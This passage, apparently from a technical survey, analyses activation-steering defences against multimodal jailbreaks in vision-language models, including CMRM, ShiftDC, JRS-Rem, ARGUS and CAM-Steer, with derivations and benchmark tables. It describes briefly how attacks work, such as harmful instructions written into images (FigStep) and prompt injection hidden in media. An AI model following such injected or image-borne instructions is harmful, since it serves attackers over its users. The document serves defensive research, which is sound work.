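The first part is largest when u points along the mean, and the second when u points along the greatest variation. Centred PCA uses only the second part. PCA without centring uses both, so it finds roughly the direction of the mean when the mean is large compared with the variation around it. In the example, the sum is 48 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so the component lies close to the direction of the mean. But if two requests gave the differences (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), the sums would be 2 and 18, and the component would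 lie along the second axis even though the mean is (−1, 0).

Centred PCA can also find the correct direction if the shifts differ mainly in size. For example, the differences (−2, 0), (−4, 0) and (−6, 0) vary along the first axis, which is also the direction of their mean. CMRM's success in experiments therefore doesn't show which kind of PCA Liu and colleagues used, and their formula specifies only that PCA is applied to the set of differences. Han and colleagues apply singular value decomposition, a closely related technique, to their own image-minus-text differences. They describe no centring step, and without one the result is the same as uncentred PCA.

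The plain mean avoids these problems. The data determine both its sign and its length, so adding the mean difference with α = 1 moves the average state with a meaningless image exactly onto the average text state. Guo and colleagues use a difference of means for the drift vector described in the previous section. However, a few extreme examples can distort a mean, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A principal component might be less affected by cancellation, but when shifts oppose each other, no single direction of movement would suit all the requests.

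Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they rescale the component after PCA. In their plot of LLaVA-1.5-7B's top-layer states, the marked distances between group centres range from about 39 to 100. Adding an unscaled component, which has length 1, at the top layer would be invisible on that scale, yet the edited states have clearly moved. The caption doesn't identify the version of CMRM, but they illustrate the plot's most extreme setting with a response from the dataset-level version. If the plot shows that version too, either they rescaled the vectors or small edits in earlier layers grew as they passed through the model.

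Someone reproducing the dataset-level method therefore has to make several choices that could change the result. A sensible version would skip the centring, point the component towards the text states, and multiply it by the average length of the differences along it. If the shifts are all similar, this takes much more work than averaging them and gives nearly the same vector.

### How strong should the edit be?

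The symbol α has two roles in CMRM. In the first equation it is an unknown property of the input, the share of the shift that is actually present. In the edit it is a number that the researcher chooses. Han and colleagues work out what happens when the two differ. If the true share is α and the researcher chooses α̂, the edited state still contains

(α − α̂)(h_c − h_t)

In the running example, if the true share were 0.5, the ideal state would be (4, 2.5). A full-strength edit gives (2, 2), which overshoots by (−2, −0.5).

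Liu and colleagues tested dataset-level edits with strengths from 0.7 to 1.2 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V. On VLSafe, ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate fell sharply between 0.7 and 0.9 and levelled off at about 2% at 1.0. Higher strengths sometimes improved safety further but often made the model less useful. They therefore recommend 1.0 for these models and datasets but warn that other models may need a different value. They ran this comparison on the same two datasets they use to report safety, so it doesn't show how well 1.0 works on unfamiliar requests.

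At a strength of 2.0, the dataset-level edit pushed the hidden states well outside their normal range. When asked how to use skis to hurt people, LLaVA-1.5-7B replied, "I am not sure about something", an evasive response that a judge could easily count as safe. The sample-level version clearly refused the same request at 0.7 but gave only a confused apology at 1.0. This is only one request, but there is good reason to expect the two versions to need different strengths, because a sample-level vector keeps the natural length of the shift, while a principal component has a length of 1 unless it is rescaled.

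Editing several layers complicates the meaning of α further. Suppose the shift is (4, 1) after one layer and the next layer leaves it unchanged. The stored vector for both layers is then (−4, −1). The first edit moves the state from (6, 3) to (2, 2), and the second moves it to (−2, 1), which removes the same shift twice. In a real model this is partly offset, because the last token attends to the unedited image tokens again at every layer and picks up some of the shift again. Even so, CMRM edits every layer by default, so α = 1.0 doesn't mean that it removes the shift exactly once.

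A strength of 1.0 also worked less well when Han and colleagues tried the dataset-level version on LLaVA-1.6-7B. The unsafe rate fell from 38.86% to 25.02% on MM-SafetyBench and from 39.06% to 32.30% on HADES. They suspect the true size of the shift varies between datasets and between requests, so no fixed α suits them all. This is plausible, but they didn't test other values of α. Another possible reason is that the pictures in these benchmarks are harmful, and CMRM is designed to keep what a picture shows.

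TBOP (short for the paper's title) uses projection instead of α. It finds the main directions in which a blank image moves the last input token's state at the final layer. Then, for each request, it removes the part of the state that lies along those directions. The amount removed depends on the request, so nobody has to estimate the size of the shift.

But projection can remove too much. In the example, projecting the direction (4, 1) out of (6, 3) leaves about (−0.35, 1.41), which has no component along that direction. The text state (1, 0) has a component of about 0.97 along it, so the edit overshoots the state that the model would have had without an image. Han and colleagues assume that the ideal state has no component along the directions they remove. The text state in the example does not satisfy this assumption, and real ones may not either, although TBOP did not lower the models'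 scores on the image-understanding tests that Han and colleagues report.

TBOP also requires choosing how many directions to remove, instead of choosing α. On MM-SafetyBench, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.6-7B was 12.81% after removing 16 directions, 5.09% after 32 and 4.60% after 64. These rates may be slightly too low, because the researchers stopped TBOP's responses as soon as a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared, which cut off any harmful text that might have followed. The improvement from 16 directions to 32 still suggests that the harmful part of the shift is spread over many directions, while dataset-level CMRM keeps only one for each layer.

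## Is one vector for a whole dataset as good as one for each input?

In CMRM's own experiments, one vector for a whole dataset lowers the unsafe rate almost as much as a separate vector for each request. On VLSafe with the original images, Liu and colleagues reduced the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 61.53% to 5.41% with the dataset-level edit and to 3.15% with the sample-level edit. The gap may be larger on other requests, depending on how much the shift varies between them and how accurately a meaningless image measures it.

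### Two kinds of error

Suppose that at some layer, request i needs the correction μ + δᵢ, the vector that would take its state with the original image to the ideal state h*. Here μ is the average correction over all requests and δᵢ is this request's own deviation from it. CMRM estimates the correction with a meaningless image, as dᵢ = h_t − h_c, and the estimate has some error εᵢ:

dᵢ = μ + δᵢ + εᵢ

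The error εᵢ arises because an empty picture doesn't have exactly the same side effects as the real one. It isn't random noise in the usual sense, since the model gives the same states each time it processes the same input.

A sample-level edit with α = 1 adds dᵢ, which includes both the deviation δᵢ and the measurement error εᵢ. A dataset-level edit adds the mean of many measurements, which averages out most of the errors but leaves out δᵢ.

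For example, suppose two requests need the corrections (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). Their mean, (−4, 0), misses each by 1. If the empty picture gives sample-level vectors of (−4, 1.5) and (−4, −1.5), they miss by only 0.5 and are the better choice. If it gives (−4, 3) and (−4, −3), they miss by 2, and the mean is better.

More generally, let D² be the average squared length of the deviations and E² that of the errors. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the deviations, the expected squared errors of the two edits are

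sample-level: E²

dataset-level, from N anchor requests: D² + (D² + E²)/N

CMRM's anchor dataset has at least 288 requests, so the last term is tiny and more anchor requests would hardly help. The sample-level vector is better when the empty picture's errors (E) are smaller than the real differences between requests (D).

Some errors affect both versions. If an empty picture always produces a weaker shift than a photograph, averaging can't correct for it. The dataset-level vector may also be wrong for users' requests if they differ from the anchor requests used to compute it. CMRM also uses a principal component instead of a mean, which can introduce the errors in direction and length described in the previous section.

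### How much do the shifts differ?

Nobody can measure D and E directly, because h* is hypothetical, but researchers can measure how similar the image-induced shifts are. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) does this for five VLMs at three layers each. It takes prompts that a model refused as text, adds a harmless image, and compares each prompt's shift with the average shift.

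Every prompt's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift in all 15 combinations of model and layer. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean cosine over 130 prompts was 0.68, whereas random directions would give about 0.01. The shifts therefore have a large part in common, but each also has a large individual part. For a shift with a cosine of 0.68, subtracting the best multiple of the average direction would leave a remainder about 73% as long as the original. Some of that remainder may reflect what the pictures show, so an edit shouldn't necessarily remove it.

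Yin and colleagues then tested how much the common direction affects refusals. They subtracted it at layer 16, scaled to the length of each prompt's own shift. On 63 prompts they had not used to estimate the direction, the refusal rate rose from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. The common direction alone recovered about 55% of the refusals lost when the image was added.

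The size of this effect is uncertain. A second run of the same edit, on a different mix of prompts, reached only 34.9%. Both runs were scored by matching refusal phrases at the first generation step. When a language model judged the responses instead, the average gain over the 15 combinations was 8 percentage points, compared with 41 by phrase matching. The judge also counted soft refusals, so it rated most of the unedited responses as refusals. The average image shift is much closer to dataset-level CMRM than the paper's "CMRM-like" edit, which uses a refusal direction computed from text alone.

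A single vector for the whole dataset works less well when different inputs need different changes. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) compared mean and per-input vectors on LLaVA-1.5. They built the vectors from contrasting text instead of contrasting images, by appending a desired and an undesired continuation to each input and subtracting one hidden state from the other.

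The goal on MM-SafetyBench was for the model to avoid helping with harmful activities, and to recommend a professional when users asked for legal, financial or health advice. A single mean vector, built only from continuations about harmful activities, reduced the model's unsafe score from 27.6% to 8.9%, about the same as the 9.4% reached with per-input vectors. But the mean vector only increased the share of advice questions where the model recommended a professional from 25.0% to 27.6%, while per-input vectors increased it to 38.2%.

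The difference was clearer on POPE, a test that asks whether an object appears in a picture. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so the vector should push towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. On the easiest part of the test, the mean vector lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 83.5%, about the same as a random direction. The per-input vectors raised it to 89.9%, although Parekh and colleagues needed the correct answers to compute them. A small network trained to predict these vectors from the input reached 87.7%.

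CMRM is closer to the case with one desired behaviour, because every request undergoes the same change, the addition of an image. A dataset-level vector should therefore work fairly well, though sample-level vectors could improve on it somewhat.

### What CMRM achieved

The table gives unsafe rates in per cent for Liu and colleagues' two edits. The last column is the rate for the unedited model on text alone.

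| Model and requests | Original, no edit | Original, dataset | Original, sample | Blank, dataset | Blank, sample | Noisy, dataset | Noisy, sample | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 1.24 | 3.15 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.80 | 4.95 | 0.79 | 7.21 | 2.25 | 4.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.09 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.58 | 5.52 | 1.91 | 6.98 | 4.13 |
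| LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak prompts | 21.52 | 8.33 | 4.55 | 9.47 | 4.17 | 7.20 | 4.92 | 12.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, jailbreak prompts | 12.42 | 4.92 | 3.03 | 8.71 | 6.06 | 8.71 | 2.27 | 3.03 |
| ShareGPT4V, jailbreak prompts | 19.32 | 3.79 | 1.14 | 6.44 | 6.06 | 8.33 | 6.06 | 10.23 |

With the original images, the dataset-level edit achieved 78% to 99% of the sample-level edit's reduction in the unsafe rate. This suggests that most of the harmful shift is the same across these requests.

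Liu and colleagues write that the sample-level version "consistently outperforms" the dataset-level one. The sample-level version has the lower unsafe rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both exceptions are for ShareGPT4V on VLSafe. With blank images, the sample-level edit left 5.52% of responses unsafe, compared with 1.58% for the dataset-level edit. With noisy images, the rates were 6.98% and 1.91%, respectively.

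These exceptions are too large to dismiss as chance. The percentages for the edited models convert to whole numbers of responses out of 888 VLSafe requests and 264 jailbreak prompts, the four fifths of each set left after the team removed the anchor requests. For ShareGPT4V with blank images, the sample-level edit therefore left 49 unsafe responses and the dataset-level edit left 14. With noisy images, the counts were 62 and 17. By comparison, the sample-level edit did better for LLaVA-1.5-7B with original images, leaving 28 unsafe responses to the dataset-level edit's 48. One of the sample-level edit's 16 wins, for ShareGPT4V on jailbreak prompts with blank images, was by a single response.

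The experiment also favours the dataset-level edit. The anchor requests came from the same two collections as the test requests, so their average shift should be close to that of the test set. Users' requests would probably be more varied.

### When the user's image is blank

There is one case where the sample-level edit has an exact target that researchers can check. If the user's image is the same meaningless image that CMRM uses for its comparison, then h_o = h_c, and at α = 1 the edit gives

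h_o + (h_t − h_c) = h_t

A sample-level edit produces the text-only state. In the previous section's example, the text gave (1, 0) and the meaningless image gave (5, 1), so the sample-level vector is (−4, −1), and adding it to (5, 1) gives (1, 0). A dataset-level edit would miss the text-only state by the difference between the stored vector and the request's own vector.

If the whole model behaved as it does on text, the unsafe rate for blank images after a sample-level edit would equal the text-only rate. On VLSafe, the two rates are fairly close: 1.24% after the edit and 1.91% on text alone for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2.25% and 0.68% for the 13B model, and 5.52% and 4.13% for ShareGPT4V. They differ more on the jailbreak prompts. LLaVA-1.5-7B had an unsafe rate of 4.17% after the edit and 12.73% on text alone, so the edited model was considerably safer than the text-only behavior it was supposed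 to match. The 13B model was less safe after the edit than on text, with unsafe rates of 6.06% and 3.03%.

The rates needn't match. Liu and colleagues don't specify the meaningless image they used for the comparison, so it may not be the blank image in the test. Even if it is, the edit changes only the last input token's state. The image tokens keep their states, and both the later layers and the response tokens can still attend to them.

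The equation above is also exact only for the first layer. Because CMRM edits every layer, it can remove the same shift more than once and push the hidden state past the text-only state. This could explain why the edited LLaVA-1.5-7B was safer than the unedited model on text alone, though the judge may also have counted confused responses as safe.

The special case also changes how to interpret ShareGPT4V's result with blank images. A sample-level edit that worked perfectly would give an unsafe rate of about 4.13%, and its measured rate of 5.52% is closer to that than the dataset-level edit's 1.58%. The dataset-level edit made the model safer than it was on text, which is more than removing the image's shift should achieve. This doesn't explain the result with noisy images, where the test image still contains a photograph.

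### Usefulness and time

Liu and colleagues measured usefulness with ScienceQA and LLaVA-Bench-COCO. ScienceQA tests accuracy on science questions. In LLaVA-Bench-COCO, GPT-4 rates a model's descriptions of photographs and answers to questions about them relative to reference answers.

| Model | LLaVA-Bench-COCO: no edit | Dataset | Sample | ScienceQA: no edit | Dataset | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
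| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.20 | 78.70 | 77.30 | 68.03 | 65.89 | 66.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 89.70 | 90.50 | 89.60 | 73.10 | 73.20 | 72.65 |
| ShareGPT4V | 92.30 | 90.10 | 91.40 | 66.73 | 65.24 | 66.13 |

No score changed by more than 2.2 points, and each edit did better than the other in three of the six comparisons. These results give no reason to prefer either edit. The LLaVA-Bench-COCO scores may be slightly too high for the dataset-level edit, because the anchor dataset included examples from that benchmark.

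Liu and colleagues describe the extra computation for the sample-level edit inconsistently. In the October 2024 preprint, they write that this edit has "significantly higher computation consumption". They removed "significantly" from the published version, and in the appendix to both versions they describe the increase as minimal. The measured times differ little. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, the sample-level edit took 0.04 seconds longer per request than the dataset-level one. The largest difference was for ShareGPT4V on VLSafe, at 3.42 and 3.83 seconds.

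Both descriptions can be right, because an edit can add computation without adding much waiting time. The sample-level edit needs two extra passes, but Wei and colleagues, whose own method also needs two, consider the added computation negligible for responses of more than 128 tokens. The three passes could also run in parallel, so the user would hardly wait longer.

The measured times also depend on response length, which probably explains why the sample-level edit added 0.29 seconds for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe but only 0.05 seconds on the jailbreak prompts. A fairer test would fix the response length and report prompt-processing time separately.

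### Does a stored vector work on other requests?

A dataset-level vector has to work on requests outside the anchor dataset, a problem that a sample-level vector avoids because it is computed from the request it corrects. Liu and colleagues tested this by estimating the dataset-level vector from VLSafe alone and applying it to both sets, with α fixed at 1.0. The table gives the unsafe rates with original images.

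| Model | VLSafe: mixed anchors | VLSafe: VLSafe anchors | Jailbreak prompts: mixed anchors | Jailbreak prompts: VLSafe anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.41 | 2.93 | 8.33 | 6.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4.95 | 4.73 | 4.92 | 5.45 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.91 | 8.90 | 3.79 | 6.82 |

Only the scores on the jailbreak prompts test whether the vector transfers, because all of VLSafe, including the requests used for testing, served as the anchor dataset. Those scores show that it does, since the unedited rates were 21.52%, 12.42% and 19.32%. But both sets consist of openly harmful text and everyday photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that the vector would work when the harmful content is in the picture.

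Liu and colleagues report that all three models were at least comparably safe on the jailbreak prompts with the new vector, but ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate rose on both sets and with all three kinds of image. On VLSafe with the original images, it rose from 1.91% (17 unsafe responses) to 8.90% (79). A mismatch between anchor and test requests can't explain this increase, because the vector came from the same requests they tested it on.

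PCA might explain it. If the software centres the differences, the principal component depends on how the anchor requests differ from each other. Adding jailbreak prompts and harmless questions to VLSafe could then change the component's direction considerably, perhaps in a way that happens to favour refusals. A difference in edit strength might also explain it, because no α is given for the main results. Comparing the component with the plain mean for both anchor datasets would test the PCA explanation.

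Other experiments suggest that the choice of anchor requests matters more than their number or the pictures paired with them. Wei and colleagues estimated their jailbreak direction ten times, each from 50 answered and 50 refused requests, and every estimate was very similar to the direction from the full dataset. Yin and colleagues found that harmless pictures and jailbreak pictures gave nearly the same average shift for the same prompts, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations. But Han and colleagues found that a direction estimated only from harmless questions barely reduced the unsafe rate (see the previous section). A developer with a limited budget is therefore better off spending it on finding harmful requests like those the model will receive.

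A vector estimated for one model may not work on another, even if their hidden states have the same size. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, a VLM from Mistral, both use states of 5,120 numbers. Yin and colleagues found that the two models' average shifts were almost perpendicular, with cosines between 0.007 and 0.038. At layer 20, Pixtral's own direction raised its refusals from 15% to 75% of 20 prompts, but LLaVA's direction lowered them to 10%. However, they needed only minutes on a single graphics processor to estimate a new vector, using between 50 and 97 prompts per layer with two passes each.

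### A less favourable test

Wei and colleagues tested CMRM for comparison with their own method and got much worse results. They used three judges, a phrase-matching rule and two models trained to detect unsafe content, and counted a response as harmful when at least two of them flagged it. All the requests had openly harmful text, and the attack success rates below are for pictures combined with written key words.

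| Model | HADES: no edit | HADES: CMRM | MM-SafetyBench: no edit | MM-SafetyBench: CMRM | RedTeam2K: no edit | RedTeam2K: CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 | 36.8 | 73.1 | 20.8 | 43.6 | 21.4 |

CMRM also reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA from 64.0% to 45.2%, whereas Liu and colleagues found a drop of about two points. The model's score on MME, a general test of image understanding, fell from 1,754.9 to 679.8.

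The harder datasets may explain some of the weaker safety results, since CMRM keeps whatever a picture adds relative to an empty one, and these pictures add harmful content. They don't explain the difference on ScienceQA, which both groups used. CMRM has no public code and its equations contradict each other, so Wei and colleagues may have implemented a different edit from the original, or one that was too strong. They report only one CMRM score per test, so their results don't show whether the dataset-level or sample-level version is better. But given these results, a developer can't rely on the loss of usefulness being as small as in the original experiments without measuring it again.

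### Which should one use?

A dataset-level vector suits a service whose requests are fairly uniform and similar to the anchor dataset. It is also better when computing capacity is limited, because each request needs only one pass. The vectors for all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B take up about 260 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so storage is hardly a concern. Keeping the vectors current takes more work, because a developer should estimate them again after changing the model and check them when the requests change.

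Sample-level vectors suit varied requests and new services that lack a representative anchor dataset. They are easier to justify when responses are long, because the extra passes then add little to the total computation. They also keep the shift's natural length and direction, which avoids the problems with principal components.

The sample-level edit needs a meaningful text-only version of each request. If a user attaches a picture of a weapon and writes "How do I make this?", the text alone is harmless. The comparison then measures how an empty picture shifts a harmless question, and Han and colleagues' anchor experiments suggest that such a shift has little to do with refusal. A dataset-level vector estimated from harmful requests would still push this request towards a refusal, but it would push harmless questions about pictures the same way, which could make the model refuse them. CMRM's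 two safety datasets can't be used to compare the two versions on such requests, because both datasets put the harm in the text.

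## Can a dataset-level direction be combined with a measurement of each input?

ShiftDC, which Zou and colleagues based on their account of safety perception distortion, can handle requests whose harm is only in the picture. It compares each request with a version in which a caption replaces the picture. If the picture shows a weapon, the caption can name it, so the harm also appears in the text version.

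ShiftDC also combines the two kinds of vector. It computes a direction from a dataset, then measures how far each user's image shifts the hidden state along that direction. It removes that part of the shift and keeps the rest.

### How ShiftDC works

Zou and colleagues took 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, a set of ordinary instructions about photographs. Each instruction came in three formats: with a picture, with written words as the image, and with both. The researchers left out five MM-SafetyBench categories, such as legal advice, where models struggle to respond safely even to text. They replaced every image with a caption, recorded the last input token's state and computed the safety direction at each layer:

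s = mean state of safe requests − mean state of unsafe requests

When a user sends a request with an image, ShiftDC does the following:

1. The VLM writes a caption for the image, with the user's request as a guide to what matters.
2. The VLM processes the request with the caption in place of the image, and the software records the state h_cap at each layer.
3. The VLM processes the original request. At each layer to be edited, the software takes the state h_o and computes the shift m = h_o − h_cap.
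4. The software finds the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction, p = ((m · s) / (s · s)) s.
5. It subtracts that part, h′ = h_o − p, and the model continues from h′.

Suppose the safety direction s is (2, 0), the captioned request gives the state (−1, 1), and the request with its image gives (3, 4). The shift is (3, 4) − (−1, 1) = (4, 3). Its dot product with s is 8, and s · s is 4, so the projection of the shift onto s is p = (8/4) × (2, 0) = (4, 0). Subtracting p gives the edited state, (3, 4) − (4, 0) = (−1, 4). The image had moved the first number from −1, on the unsafe side, to 3, on the safe side. The edit moves it back to −1 and leaves the second number at 4.

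ShiftDC doesn't require choosing an edit strength. The sign and length of s don't matter either, because replacing s with −s or 2s gives the same p. ShiftDC therefore avoids the sign and scaling problems that make CMRM's dataset-level version hard to reproduce.

### Why everything depends on the caption

In the example, the edited state and the captioned state have the same first number. This always happens along the safety direction, as taking the dot product of the edited state with s shows:

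h′ · s = h_o · s − p · s

Since p · s = m · s, and m = h_o − h_cap,

h′ · s = h_o · s − (h_o − h_cap) · s = h_cap · s

ShiftDC changes the hidden state's component along the safety direction from its value with the image to its value with the caption. Everything perpendicular to that direction still comes from the image.

If the caption leaves out the harm, the edit can't restore it. Suppose the VLM describes the weapon as "a metal object on a table", so the captioned state is (2, 1) instead of (−1, 1). The shift is then (1, 3), the edit removes only (1, 0), and the edited state (2, 4) stays on the safe side. Captions should work best on images of written words, which the VLM can copy out, and worst on pictures whose danger is subtle.

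The edit can also move the state in the wrong direction. If the image state in the first example were (−3, 4), the image would have made the request look more dangerous than its caption did. ShiftDC would still move the state to (−1, 4), closer to "safe". This could matter for newer VLMs such as Gemma 3, where D'Incà and colleagues found that images move states towards refusal.

Matching the caption along one direction also doesn't make the model behave as it would with the caption. As with CMRM, the model can still attend to the unedited image tokens, and the rest of the shift remains. Guo and colleagues lowered the ASR by removing drift perpendicular to their refusal direction, and ShiftDC keeps that kind of movement.

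Editing several layers causes less trouble here than in CMRM. Zou and colleagues count only two extra passes, one to write the caption and one to read the captioned request. This suggests that the software measures h_o during the final, edited pass, so each layer's edit removes only the shift that earlier edits left. CMRM's stored vectors, by contrast, can remove the same shift repeatedly.

### What ShiftDC achieved

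Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC with two methods that don't edit hidden states, ECSO and AdaShield. ECSO replaces the image with a caption. It normally does this only after the model judges its own first response unsafe, but in this comparison it replaced every image. AdaShield adds a prompt telling the model to examine the image and refuse unsafe requests. FigStep, one of the benchmarks, writes a harmful instruction in an image and asks the model to fill in a list of steps.

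The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first four rows are ASRs in per cent, counted by matching refusal phrases, and lower is better. The last three are scores for general ability, where higher is better.

| Test | No defence | ECSO | AdaShield | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 45.4 | 40.3 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, written words | 69.3 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 39.7 |
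| MM-SafetyBench, both | 70.5 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
| FigStep | 62.4 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| MME, perception | 1507.4 | 1487.2 | 1501.2 | 1507.4 |
| MME, cognition | 355.7 | 350.9 | 352.8 | 356.2 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 30.4 |

ECSO is the most informative comparison because it shows how safe the model is when it sees only the caption. On written words, the caption alone lowers the ASR by 26.3 percentage points, and ShiftDC lowers it by 29.6. On FigStep, the reductions are 52.7 and 53.9 points. Most of ShiftDC's safety gain therefore seems to come from the caption, as expected from the proof.

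ShiftDC also lets the model keep using the image. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, the model's score falls by 5.1 points with ECSO but only 0.1 with ShiftDC. The ordinary version of ECSO would probably reduce the score less, since it would leave most harmless images in place.

The results were similar for the other models. Across all five VLMs, the ASR on written words was 60.5% to 74.4% before the edit and 32.1% to 45.4% after it. The rates after the edit are still high partly because the averages include the categories that the researchers left out of the safety direction. Among the four models tested on MM-Vet, the largest drop in score was 1.2 points, for Qwen-VL-7B.

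To look for false alarms, Zou and colleagues asked four of the models whether harmless requests were harmful. The share of wrong "yes" answers rose by at most 1.6 points after the edit. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because the requests a model calls harmful may not be the ones it refuses.

ShiftDC is slow compared with other edits. On MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B took an average of 0.34 seconds per response without it and 0.60 seconds with it. On MME, the time rose from 0.40 to 0.65 seconds, so captioning slows harmless requests too. The captioning step takes longer than a single forward pass because the model has to generate the caption token by token. The relative increase should be smaller when responses are long.

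### Removing the shift only when it is large

Wei and colleagues avoid captions in their method, JRS-Rem. Their jailbreak direction d, estimated from HADES, points from refused requests towards answered ones. With Δ = h_o − h_t as the image's shift for each user's request, the edit is

h′ = h_o − (Δ · d) d, if (Δ · d) / ‖Δ‖ > 0.2

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the shift. The condition is a limit on the cosine between the shift and the jailbreak direction. This cosine tended to be above 0.3 for requests that got past the model's safety training and below 0.1 for harmless ones, so most harmless requests go through unedited. The condition also means that the edit never moves a state away from refusal, as ShiftDC's can.

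By the same proof as before, the edited state has the same position along d as the text-only state. JRS-Rem reduced the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench requests in which the text is harmless and the image carries the harm, even though one might expect the edit to fail on such requests. On HADES, the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell less, from 67.0% to 35.3%, while that of InternVL-Chat-19B fell from 67.7% to 3.6%.

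One possible reason is that d separates refusing from answering, while ShiftDC's s separates unsafe requests from safe ones. JRS-Rem can remove the shift towards answering while leaving the image's harmful content in the rest of the state, where the model may still detect it. This fits Wei and colleagues' view that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

The edit from Yin and colleagues' audit is a simpler mixture, which takes its direction from the average shift and its size from each prompt:

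h′ = h_o − ‖Δ‖ v, where v is the average shift scaled to length 1

Measuring the size of the shift makes sense because, at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak pictures pushed hidden states further than harmless pictures did, although in nearly the same direction. The researchers also tried editing only when the shift was longer than the median in their calibration set. The refusal rate rose by an average of 21.6 percentage points with this condition and 21.9 without it, across nine combinations of model and layer. A developer could therefore leave many harmless requests unedited with almost no loss of safety, at least on the LLaVA and Pixtral models in that test.

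### Steering just far enough

Another approach measures how far a state is from a boundary, with no second version of the request. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, use it against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an image, video or recording that the user asks about. They train a probe to tell states in which the model follows the attacker from states in which it follows the user. The probe gives a state h the score w · h + b, which is positive when the model is following the attacker. To bring the score down to −τ, a chosen safety margin beyond the boundary, the edit is

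h′ = h − αw, with α = max(0, (w · h + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and τ = 5. The state (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The strength is (20 + 5) / 25 = 1, so the edited state is (0, 0), which scores −5 as intended. A state that already scores −5 or less gets no edit.

Lu and colleagues define their basic edit with a vector of length 1, but their formula for α is correct only for a step along w itself. In an implementation that uses a vector of length 1, the divisor should be ‖w‖, which gives a strength of 5 in the example. A strength of 1 would leave the state at (2.4, 3.2), with a score of 15, still on the attacker's side.

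On images, ARGUS reduced the share of injected instructions that the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B carried out correctly from 25.1% to 0.1%. Accuracy on the user's own instructions rose from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% the model reached without an attack. The method added about 3 milliseconds per request.

Adjusting the strength contributed little to this. With a fixed strength, the model carried out only 0.7% of injected instructions and correctly carried out 45.9% of the user's. On video, the fixed strength was slightly more accurate than the adjusted one. ARGUS also has a probe that detects injections before any editing and another that blocks responses when the edit has failed. Removing the blocking step raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 4.3%, a bigger change than removing the adjustable strength caused. The full method also applies a fixed edit to the first response token and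 adjusts the edit only for later tokens.

These results don't show that the formula would restore refusals, because injected instructions are often harmless and all the test attacks asked the model to print random strings. For harmful requests, the formula would rely on a probe to detect the danger, where ShiftDC relies on a caption. A probe trained on text would be a poor choice, since such probes classified most unsafe image requests as safe in Zou and colleagues' experiment.

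### A direction for each kind of harm

A single safety direction may also miss differences between kinds of harm. *Hydra* (Wang et al.) proposes CAM-Steer, which estimates a separate direction for each of seven categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm. The method compares the current hidden state with the average safe and unsafe states in each category and gives the category a risk score from 0 to 1. These scores determine the direction and size of the edit.

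For the direction, CAM-Steer adds up the category directions, each multiplied by its risk score. It first removes the part of each direction that lies along the current state, so that the edit can rotate the state without changing its length. If z is the state scaled to length 1, and u is the combined direction, also scaled to length 1, then

h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · z + sin θ · u)

Each risk category has a maximum angle. The rotation angle θ is the average of these maximums, weighted by the prompt's risk scores, and then multiplied by its highest score. Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 for violence, with a maximum of 30°, and 0.4 for privacy, with a maximum of 15°. The weighted average is (24 + 6) / 1.2 = 25°, so the edit rotates the state by 0.8 × 25° = 20°. If all of a prompt's risk scores are zero, its state stays unchanged.

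On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CAM-Steer raised the share of harmful prompts handled safely to 92.7%, 5.6 percentage points above contrastive activation addition, which uses a single fixed vector. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, CAM-Steer scored 96.0%, compared with 85.0% for the fixed vector. CAM-Steer edited fewer than 4% of this model's inputs on the general tests.

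Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each version handled safely.

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.79 | 92.71 | 97.50 |
| One detector and one direction | 88.00 | 87.93 | 96.21 |
| Highest-scoring category only | 93.14 | 90.57 | 97.29 |
| Fixed angle | 89.00 | 88.14 | 96.50 |
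| Addition instead of rotation | 87.43 | 83.55 | 95.86 |

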